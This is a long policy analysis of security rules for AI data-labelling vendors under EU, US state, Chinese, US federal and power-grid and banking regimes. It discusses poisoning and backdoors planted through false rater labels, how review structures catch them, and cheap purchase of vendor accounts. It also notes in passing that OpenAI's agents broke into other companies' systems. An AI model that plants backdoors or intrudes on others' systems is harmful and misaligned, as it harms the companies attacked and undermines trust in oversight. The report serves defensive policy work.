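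During the first year, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents under Article 91 and conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

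The Commission can go further if it finds a serious problem. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that found poisoned data after release could therefore lose access to the EU market and have to pay to retrain the model.

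The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives the date as the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives the 29th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission has not publicly named the companies it asked. According to Mondaq, the security questions cover physical, human and AI-related risks, and "human" could include outside workers. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

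The Commission sends these requests to the company that provides the model. To learn how a vendor screens the people who rate an unreleased model, the Commission has to ask the developer, which may be unable to answer if it has no right to audit the vendor. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, so developers have a legal reason to obtain records they might otherwise leave with the vendor.

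Workers could also report problems to the AI Office, which, according to Mätzler, has opened a whistleblower tool. But a worker like Katya could not tell the office which developer to investigate.

### RAND's security levels and the focus on weights

The Code suggests that signatories compare their security with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing its weights.

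| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
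| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND concentrates on weights because they combine the results of all the inputs to a model, such as data, research and computing power. A thief can run the model without paying for those inputs and can train away its safeguards. The developer can't get the weights back or shut off the copy. RAND therefore recommends keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people reach them, hardening the software that connects to them and preparing for insider threats. The Code's appendix lists very similar measures. The Code's minimum security goal, which covers insiders and non-state attackers, is roughly RAND's level 3.

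Strict limits on who can access the model weights may still stop attackers who enter the developer's network with a vendor's stolen password. But a high security level does not protect instructions stored on the vendor's own servers or prevent a rater from submitting false labels.

Attacking a vendor can cost much less than stealing a developer's weights. Sellers offered AlgorithmWatch's reporters Outlier accounts for $25 and $70, well within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, although the reporters never received one. A developer could therefore protect its weights from a criminal syndicate while an amateur buys access to its prompts. The damage would usually be much smaller than losing the weights, so regulators have good reason to start with weights, but less reason to stop there, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can influence the finished model without stealing anything.

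### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover a data vendor, whatever its revenue, unless the vendor also trains such a model.

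Each large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). External parties could include a vendor's engineer who tries to copy the weights. But a rater who reads confidential prompts has not touched the weights, and one who submits false labels changes them only through a training run the developer authorised.

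The other required subjects also leave the handling of vendors to the developer's discretion. Mayer Brown (2025) lists risk assessments, incident response and internal governance, but nothing specifically about training data. The list also includes the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law therefore treats testing firms as a source of independent judgement, although they could also create a risk if they see an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

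The law's weakness is that each developer largely writes its own rules. If a developer includes vendors in its framework and then breaks its promise, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that leaves vendors out faces no such penalty, so the law may discourage specific commitments about them.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of its training instructions from a vendor. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only certain employees who work on serious risks. Most raters are contractors of another company, so they would have to rely on other laws or on a promise such as the one in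 OpenAI's supplier code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A general duty of reasonable protection could have covered a developer's choice of vendors, since a court might find it unreasonable to give an unreleased model to a vendor that doesn't vet its workers. Amendments have since made the law much more like California's, and it now centres on published frameworks.

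New York's law still differs from California's in how it supervises developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises how banks manage their vendors. The office's staff could apply that experience to AI developers, but they would need legal authority to demand more than the law's text requires.

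Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, which could reveal problems that developers leave out of their own reports. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer whose framework omits data vendors could pass without anyone examining those vendors. The audit could expose the omission if auditors must also judge whether the framework covers the main risks.

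Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. An agency with that power could make the better terms in vendor contracts a common minimum. It could also update that minimum faster than a legislature could, which matters because estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs are still changing. Existing federal rules on foreign access and defence procurement are separate from these state laws.

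### China's requirements for annotators

China regulates data labelling, which it usually calls annotation, more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China must write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. Officials can ask a company to explain its training data and annotation rules. The measures do not apply to a company that only develops a model and does not offer it to the public there.

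In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published more detailed requirements, numbered TC260-003, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated into English. The provider must train annotators in the rules, the tools, quality checks and data security, then test them and let only those who pass work. It must also retrain and retest them regularly, and suspend or remove them when necessary.

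Under TC260's rules, the same person cannot both label and review a task. At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety work, such as deciding whether an answer is harmful. For ordinary work, the provider may check a sample from each batch. Annotators must also have enough time for each task, a rule that would have helped the Brazilian workers who checked content for Meta.

China published its national standard on annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It covers the security of annotation platforms and tools, the annotation rules, the annotators and the checking of results, and calls for records of the work. These can serve as provenance records if they identify the account used to annotate each item. Because the standard deals with the annotation work itself, an outside vendor can apply it as readily as a developer can.

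Much of this is meant to control content. TC260's document lists 31 risks in training data and model outputs, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and the rules given to annotators must cover all of them. Being able to recognise forbidden political content does not necessarily make an annotator harder to bribe. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may help explain why one document covers political content, accurate labels and protected data.

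Even so, separating labelling from review helps defend against poisoning. Suppose again that 1% of workers are hostile, that the platform assigns 100,000 items at random, and that honest reviewers catch every false label. If reviewers can only approve or reject labels, a false label gets through only when the item's annotator and reviewer are both hostile. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, so about ten false labels would get through, compared with about 1,000 without review.

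The benefit disappears if reviewers can change labels without a second approval, because a single hostile reviewer could then replace correct labels with false ones and make about 1,000 items wrong again. A vendor that adopts the Chinese rule should therefore have another person approve every correction. Checking only a sample, as TC260 allows for ordinary work, also protects much less against a small attack.

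The Chinese requirements offer less protection against impostors. TC260's tests assess whether annotators are competent, but someone can pass and then let another person use the account. TC260 also recommends, but does not require, storing data from safety annotation separately, which gives some protection against theft.

The detailed Chinese texts are formally voluntary. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can normally ignore unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory, and TC260-003 is a technical document rather than a statute. But many AI services offered to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch, and companies use TC260's requirements for that assessment. A developer that needs approval therefore has a strong practical reason to follow them. This doesn't apply to a foreign developer that doesn't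 offer its model in China, even if it hires Chinese annotators.

### Regulating vendors or holding developers responsible

Lawmakers who want to go further could impose security duties directly on data vendors or hold developers responsible for what their vendors do. The choice matters most when a security failure harms someone who is not a party to the contract.

The best argument for regulating vendors directly is that several developers use the same ones. If OpenAI pays Mercor for better security, its rivals get part of the benefit without paying, so each customer has a reason to spend too little. Contracts can also prevent customers from warning one another. OpenAI's data processing addendum, for example, restricts whom a vendor may tell about a breach. A regulator could require one full report and pass the relevant parts to every affected customer.

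A statute would also help developers that are too small to negotiate good terms, and its penalties would not depend on contractual liability limits. It might also help careful vendors, which can lose work to less careful ones because thorough worker checks slow their hiring and raise their prices. If every vendor had to meet the same minimum, customers could no longer save money by choosing the least careful one.

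Direct rules would be hard to enforce, however. The EU can put pressure on any developer in the world that wants to sell its model in Europe, but a labelling company in Kenya or the Philippines may sell nothing there. California is better placed because Scale and Mercor are based in San Francisco, but their subcontractors and workers are often abroad.

There are also many more vendors than developers. The Code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while SOMO traced at least 30 data work platforms serving five technology companies. The drafters wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people for its current work alone. A regulator that also had to supervise every labelling firm might check little more than whether each had the right certificate.

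A single rule for all AI data vendors would be hard to write because the right controls depend on the project. The developer knows which projects are sensitive, but a regulator would have to learn this from the companies or set the same requirements for everyone, including workers on less sensitive tasks such as labeling street signs.

The developer is also the only company that can see all the data together. Inspections of individual vendors could miss an attack split between two stages of training, like the one Sanderson and colleagues tested. A law that made vendors mainly responsible for integrity might weaken security, because developers could cite a vendor's licence as a reason to do less testing themselves.

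If regulators punish a developer only for the vendor failures it knew about, the developer is safer asking its vendors fewer questions. The law would therefore need to require specific steps, such as obtaining provenance records and testing vendor data, and to hold the developer responsible for not taking them.

These harms call for different duties. When a rival reads stolen grading instructions, the developer bears most of the loss, so it already has a reason to demand protection in its contract. A poisoned model can harm the public, so the law should make the developer check the data, whoever supplied it. When hackers steal passport scans and interview recordings, the victims are the vendor's workers, who can't negotiate how the vendor secures their data. The vendor should owe them that protection directly, as it already does under privacy law in many places.

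This leaves a modest role for direct regulation. The law could require large vendors that serve several developers to report serious breaches to a regulator and every affected customer within a fixed time. Regulators could check compliance without deciding how each vendor should screen a photograph labeller. Most other duties would work better as requirements on developers to control their supply chains. No published evidence compares the two approaches, and China has not released figures on whether its rules for annotators have reduced sabotage.

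The EU could make much of this change without a new law. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could agree on adequate checks for tampering, including hidden test items, independent re-labelling and tests on combined data. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027. A review could extend background checks to vendor administrators who can alter training data, even if they have no access to the weights.

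## US federal rules on foreign access and defence procurement

The United States has no federal law on the security of AI data vendors, but three sets of rules can affect whom a vendor assigns to a project. The Justice Department restricts foreign access to Americans' personal data, the Commerce Department controls exports of technology, and the Defense Department sets conditions for the companies it buys from. Much of what an ordinary rater sees falls outside all three sets of rules.

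### Americans' personal data and six countries

In February 2024 President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which told the Attorney General to stop certain governments from obtaining sensitive data about Americans through ordinary business deals. The resulting rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. Before then, no federal law generally stopped an American company from giving those governments access by hiring a vendor or an employee. A federal committee could review foreign investments in companies that held such data, but only one deal at a time, and it had no power over hiring.

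L&E Global's *USA* lists the rule's six "countries of concern" as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons". These include foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries, and foreigners elsewhere who work for one of those governments or for a company based in one of those countries. A foreign company is a covered person if, for example, people living in China own half of it. The Attorney General can also individually designate anyone as a covered person.

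For most individuals, the test is where they live. In the examples in the Department of Justice regulation *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), a Chinese citizen in the United States counts as a US person, and a Russian citizen living in the European Union is normally not a covered person.

Most of the rule applies only to bulk data, which it defines by the number of Americans whose data is involved over 12 months.

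| Kind of data | Amount that counts as bulk |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as measurements of proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
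| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. Anonymised and encrypted data count too. The rule covers some data about government staff and sites in any amount.

A company may not sell bulk data to a covered person. Hiring a covered person as an employee or vendor with access to the data is usually a "restricted transaction", which is lawful only if the company meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If the work involves access to bulk genomic data, the company may not hire a covered person at all.

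CISA requires multi-factor authentication, access logs and prompt removal of access for people who leave. It also requires measures, such as masking or encryption, that keep covered persons from seeing identifiable data. The company must also run a compliance programme, commission an independent audit for each year in which it engages in restricted transactions, and keep records for ten years. According to LexBlog, violations can lead to civil and criminal penalties, including for people who help others commit them.

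### Labelling health records from Shenzhen

Suppose an American vendor wants a freelance doctor in Shenzhen to label the diagnoses in notes on 12,000 US patients, so that a developer can train a medical model on the labels. Even without the patients' names, the notes are health data about more than 10,000 Americans. The doctor is a covered person because she lives in China and is not a US citizen.

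The rule still applies to the vendor even though she is a freelancer. The definition in *Employment agreement*, from the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), excludes independent contractors, so her contract is a vendor agreement, which is subject to the same security requirements.

Those requirements are awkward for labelling because the doctor has to read a note to label it. The vendor could remove dates, places and unusual details until nobody could link a note to a patient. The rule would still apply, but such thorough de-identification may be the way to comply with it. If the labels depend on details such as the timing of a rare illness, the vendor should probably hire a doctor who lives somewhere else.

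Splitting the work into three batches of 4,000 patients would not keep it below the threshold, which applies to the total the vendor gives the same person in a year. Six doctors with 2,000 patients each might all stay below the threshold, provided the vendor did not divide the work to evade the rule. But the rule defines access as the ability to read or copy data, regardless of the effect of the security requirements. If the vendor keeps all 12,000 notes in one system and relies on permission settings to separate the doctors, each doctor may count as having access to all of the notes, so separate datasets would be safer.

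The rule is weaker further down the supply chain. CustomsMobile (2025), which reproduces federal regulations, includes an example in which another company employs a covered person and gives them an American company's data "without the U.S. person's knowledge or direction". Neither the vendor agreement between the two companies nor the employment agreement is a restricted transaction, unless the parties set up the arrangement to evade the rule. An American vendor could therefore send the notes to a labelling company in Kenya without breaking the rule, even if that company hired somebody in Shenzhen without telling the vendor.

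The vendor therefore has little legal reason to ask who its subcontractor employs. A developer can create a contractual reason by requiring a staffing list that gives each worker's country of residence, with a flow-down clause that extends the requirement to subcontractors. Repeated identity checks would also give the vendor useful evidence, because the rule covers what a company reasonably should have known as well as what it knew.

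### What the data rule leaves out

Now suppose the same doctor compares poems written by an unreleased model. The prompts, the poems and her choices contain no health, financial or location data about real Americans, so the rule would not apply even if she read a million pairs and the developer's full grading instructions. The Justice Department wrote the rule to prevent blackmail, espionage and the tracking of individuals, and a list of a model's weaknesses is of little use for any of these. Such a list is very useful to a rival developer, but the rule is not meant to protect commercial secrets.

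The rule does not address poisoned labels either. Its definition of access includes the ability to edit data, but only the kinds of data the rule protects.

Some preference data contains personal information, because developers may take prompts from real conversations in which users describe symptoms or paste in bank statements. If a project includes health questions from more than 10,000 Americans, the developer and vendor have to treat it like the patients' notes. A vendor therefore needs to know where the prompts came from, but developers often do not tell it.

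A vendor's personnel files are more likely to be subject to the rule. Face images, voice prints and "keyboard usage patterns" count as biometric identifiers once a company enrols them in a system that recognises people. Mercor says it hired about 24,000 contractors in the United States in 2025, and face scans of one in twenty of them would exceed the threshold of 1,000. If a vendor of this size hired an engineer in Moscow to maintain its identity system, it would have to meet CISA's requirements. The eCFR gives a similar example, in which an American company stores face scans to train facial-recognition software and hires a project manager in a country of concern. However, a rater in Moscow who read an unreleased model's answers might fall outside the rule.

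Contracts can cover some of what the rule omits. For instance, OpenAI bars its vendors from using people in comprehensively sanctioned territories, whatever data they handle.

### When showing someone technology is an export

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, as Just Security explains. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Letting someone read a document or explaining it to them can count as a release. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons under these rules.

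The same worker can therefore be treated differently under the two systems.

| Worker | Justice Department's data rule | Release of controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in California on a work visa | Not a covered person unless individually designated | An export to China |
| Russian citizen living in Berlin | Normally not a covered person | An export to Germany, with Russian nationality also relevant |
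| Kenyan citizen living in Shanghai | A covered person | An export to China, with Kenyan nationality also relevant |
| US citizen living in Shanghai | Not a covered person unless individually designated | An export to China, because the technology leaves the United States |

A vendor subject to both sets of rules needs to know each worker's nationality and where they live, although anti-discrimination law limits how it may ask and what it may do with the answer. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the country, the person and the intended use.

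Most controlled AI items are hardware. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development*, which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions advanced graphics processors, powerful servers, supercomputers and some technologies for training models. Dille's (2026) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* reports that a further interim rule in November 2026 also concerned chips. Raters rarely handle any of these items. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most capable unpublished models, but that May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

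The department can still restrict a particular model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 needed a licence for export to any country or release to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

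A similar order for an unreleased model would immediately stop much of the human work on it. Raters in Nairobi and Manila would lose access, and so would a rater in Ohio on a student visa. A vendor could keep its American raters working if it had recorded nationality during its identity checks, but if it had recorded only whether each person passed, it would have to stop everyone until it had checked their nationalities.

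Ordinary grading instructions and comparisons of poems are probably not controlled technology, even when they are valuable secrets. A model's answers in a safety test are harder to classify because, according to Just Security, a model's output can itself be controlled technology, depending on its content and who receives it. A tester who asks an unreleased model for help with a chemical weapon may get information that would need a licence. If the tester is a foreign national, the testing firm may have made an illegal export, even though it could not have known beforehand what the model would produce.

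### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and research universities handle deemed exports with a technology control plan, which sets written rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements for such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that every leading AI developer have one if its foreign staff might come across controlled information.

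The paper proposes one important change to the usual plan, which is to have developers log what employees ask a model and what it produces. A log normally shows who opened a stored file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. The paper's focus on contacts and conduct in screening comes from the arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from technical data.

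A company with a plan still needs licences. Each application covers one person and includes their CV, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. There are exceptions for some technology and for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for them. A developer can't always predict which set of rules an output will fall under, so Just Security accepts that some employees may have to stay out of tests meant to draw out weapons information.

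The proposal concerns developers' own employees, but testing firms could use it too. A firm with 40 testers in one office could keep a separate account for weapons tests, log every answer and admit only people it had cleared. The proposal would work badly on a platform like Outlier, where people work at home and some rent out their accounts, because the firm would not reliably know the nationality of the person reading the answers. The logs, like a vendor's screenshots, would be a second copy of the secrets, so the firm should restrict access to them at least as tightly as access to the tests.

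Some officials would probably find the proposal too lenient. Just Security cites a report in The Information that members of the Trump administration had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, several administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. They can point to the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and gave them to China.

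A ban would stop some thefts of this kind, but it would also exclude a large share of the field's researchers. It would not stop impostors who claim to be American, like the North Korean worker at KnowBe4, or Americans who take money from a foreign government. The stronger criticism of control plans is that people change after they are hired. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider threats, told the Journal that companies usually verify someone's identity and then trust what they do. His company profits from this argument, but account rentals on Outlier support it. Just Security recommends continuous vetting only for the most sensitive roles, so a developer would have to rely on its logs to notice changes in everyone else.

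The proposal also depends on government help, because California's law on background reports makes it hard for companies to investigate foreign ties confidentially. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". This is the most direct federal measure so far on vetting AI workers, but it is voluntary for the companies. A developer could ask for help vetting both its own staff and a vendor's administrators.

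### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's suppliers

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is the only one of the three sets of rules that mentions data poisoning. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, then change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors must follow the framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

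The framework must cover "risk posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", including insider threats. This means the department's own workforce, so the clause does not require anyone to vet a data vendor's raters. A separate clause covers risks to the supply chains of AI systems, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and other clauses cover tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reports. Congress left the department to decide whether to use the supply-chain clause to require checks on labels that a developer buys and on the people who make them.

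Contractors must comply if they have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. Scale AI has sold AI systems directly to the Pentagon and could be one of them. A vendor that only supplies ratings to OpenAI has no agreement with the department, so the duties would apply to it only if OpenAI had to pass them on.

The act gives the department a good basis for requiring that. It defines the technology to include "data used in the development of such system", along with source code and model weights. On a literal reading, this covers every comparison that went into a general-purpose model the Pentagon buys, including some that the developer bought years earlier and has no provenance records for. The department will probably ask for less, because the act directs it to tailor requirements narrowly and to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. The strictest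 requirements are for the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to that of national security systems.

According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the framework is to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for assessing contractors' security. CMMC already applies to many subcontractors that handle the department's information, so the department could readily use it to regulate data vendors. The firm thinks the new requirements could become a general standard because the Pentagon buys so much. This seems plausible for access controls, since a developer is unlikely to run two labelling platforms. It is less likely for screening, because a developer can assign a small vetted team to defence work without changing how it screens other workers.

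The act sets no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The department does not appear to have published the framework as of late November, so contractors have no rules under section 1513 to follow yet.

Section 1512, a neighbouring section of the act, covers the AI systems that the department uses. It calls for a policy on data poisoning, unauthorised access and other risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for a report on threats and security measures.

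In May 2026, the Pentagon also proposed requiring contractors and subcontractors at any level to disclose foreign ownership and influence if their defence work is worth more than $5 million, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). They would have three business days to report relevant changes. The proposal generally exempts commercial products and services, which may include much data labelling, though an official could still demand disclosure for contracts involving sensitive data. Disclosing a vendor's foreign investors would not identify a foreign agent among its raters.

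### Federal measures in the autumn of 2026

The only new binding rule that clearly applies to some AI subcontractors is a clause on large language models from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. It took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must check the subcontractors that handle government data while helping to develop or run a model, and pass certain duties on to them. For these checks, contractors can rely partly on attestations and existing audit reports. A vendor that rates answers from a government chatbot would probably have to comply, but the vendor that supplied the model's original preference data would not, because it never handled government data.

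In October, the Defense Department issued its own contract language on whether a model's answers are accurate and politically neutral. This language also applies to subcontractors. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, buyers may ask how a company trained and evaluated its model, so a developer may have to describe its human feedback. The article doesn't mention any requirement to describe how the developer vets the people who give that feedback.

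President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these specifically includes vetting workers or securing data vendors. A company could include both in its internal controls, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

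A Senate bill introduced the same day, S. 5601, is more specific. It would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe their personnel vetting, insider-threat measures, access controls and supply-chain security, and recertify this information every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected sabotage of their models, and would have 72 hours to report anything posing an acute national security risk.

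The bill would require disclosure but set no minimum standard for vetting, so a developer could truthfully report that it leaves rater screening to its vendors. The Pentagon would still learn which developers do this. A developer that found a backdoor in purchased data would also have a clear duty to report it. OpenAI's supplier terms do not clearly impose such a duty on vendors.

One of the sponsors, Senator Jim Banks, also wrote to the Pentagon on 7 October asking it to assess insider threats at AI companies. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, his letter focuses on employees who could steal weights or insert backdoors. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about how those models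 were trained. MeriTalk's article on the bill, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, mentions no requirements for workers or vendors.

Neither bill has passed. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, so its sponsors may try to add it to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of that act already includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Defense Department. As of 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, and the coming change of party control in both chambers made its contents hard to predict.

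## Vendor rules for power grids and banks

Power companies in North America and financial firms in the European Union must follow binding rules about their outside suppliers. The grid rules focus on people with access to critical computers. The financial rules focus on contracts and let supervisors inspect the most important suppliers directly. Both contain useful models for AI data work, although nobody has shown that either has reduced breaches.

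### Background checks on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for companies that generate and transmit electricity. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, and both bodies can enforce them. Utilities classify their control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much their loss or misuse could harm the grid. Most of the strict requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

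NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the current standard on personnel, covers people who can log in to these systems or enter unescorted the rooms that house them. Among medium-impact systems, the checks apply only to those connected to outside networks. Before granting access, the utility must confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, covering their current residence and anywhere else they lived for at least six months in that period. If a full check is impossible, the utility must do as much as it can and document the reason. The utility sets its own criteria for judging the results and must renew the assessment at least every seven years.

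Contractors and vendors' staff need the same assessment. A vendor can assess its own people, but the utility must have a way to verify that the vendor did it properly. The requirement covers an outside engineer who maintains a control system but exempts utility employees who never work with one.

The utility must also train people before giving them access and compare active accounts with its authorisation records every quarter. Within 24 hours of someone leaving, it must end their ability to log in remotely or enter alone. When someone changes jobs and the utility decides they no longer need some of their access, it must remove that access by the end of the next day.

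CIP-004-7 sets lighter requirements for people who only read sensitive information about the systems. The utility must authorise their access, review it every 15 months and remove it promptly when they leave, but need not check their criminal records. A rater who reads an AI developer's grading instructions has a similar kind of access.

### Vendor terms in grid procurement

A second standard, CIP-013-2, has applied to purchases since October 2022. It requires each utility to have a written plan for managing supply-chain risks to its high- and medium-impact systems. LADWP's *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) notes that this requires vendors' cooperation. The utility's buying process must address notice of security incidents, joint responses to them, disclosure of known weaknesses, checks that software is genuine, and control of vendors' remote access. It must also address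 how vendors report that one of their employees should lose access, since the utility may not know that a vendor's engineer has resigned.

However, CIP-013-2 does not make a utility responsible for the contract's final wording or for whether the vendor obeys it. A utility that asks for notice of incidents and doesn't get it can still comply by handling the risk another way. The first version of the standard had only an unofficial definition of "vendor", according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth* (2019).

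In September 2025 FERC found that the plans required by the current standards were insufficient. Its Order No. 912 (Federal Register, 2025) notes that utilities can install equipment without reassessing it, however long ago they bought it. FERC told NERC to set a maximum time between assessment and installation, and to require utilities to reassess vendors periodically under existing contracts. Utilities will also have to document, track and respond to every supply-chain risk they identify.

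NERC has until the first half of 2027 to submit the new standards. Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* reports that a draft would require a new assessment before installation if the last one is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems or 36 months old for medium-impact ones.

FERC approved separate revisions to eleven standards in March 2026, and they take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the revisions will extend the personnel checks to people who administer computers shared by several systems. A mistake or dishonesty by one such administrator can affect every system on the shared machine.

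### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It also covers their suppliers of information and communications technology, such as cloud companies. Under Article 28, a financial firm that buys these services remains fully responsible for its legal duties.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for these services, showing which ones support critical or important functions. It must report on new contracts at least once a year and give supervisors the full register on request. Before signing a contract, it must investigate the supplier and consider whether it would become too dependent on a company that is hard to replace.

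Article 30 sets minimum contract terms. Every contract must state where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing these locations. The supplier must help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed beforehand, and cooperate with the firm's supervisors. The contract must also provide for the return of the firm's data if the supplier becomes insolvent.

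Contracts for critical functions need stronger terms, including "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the customer and its supervisor, according to the official text reproduced by Cyberday. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. If a security test might harm other customers, Article 26 lets several firms share one test led by one of them.

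Under Article 29, a financial firm must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it or its supervisor from monitoring the service. The firm must also have a tested plan for leaving a critical supplier without disrupting its business, including how to move the work to another supplier or in-house.

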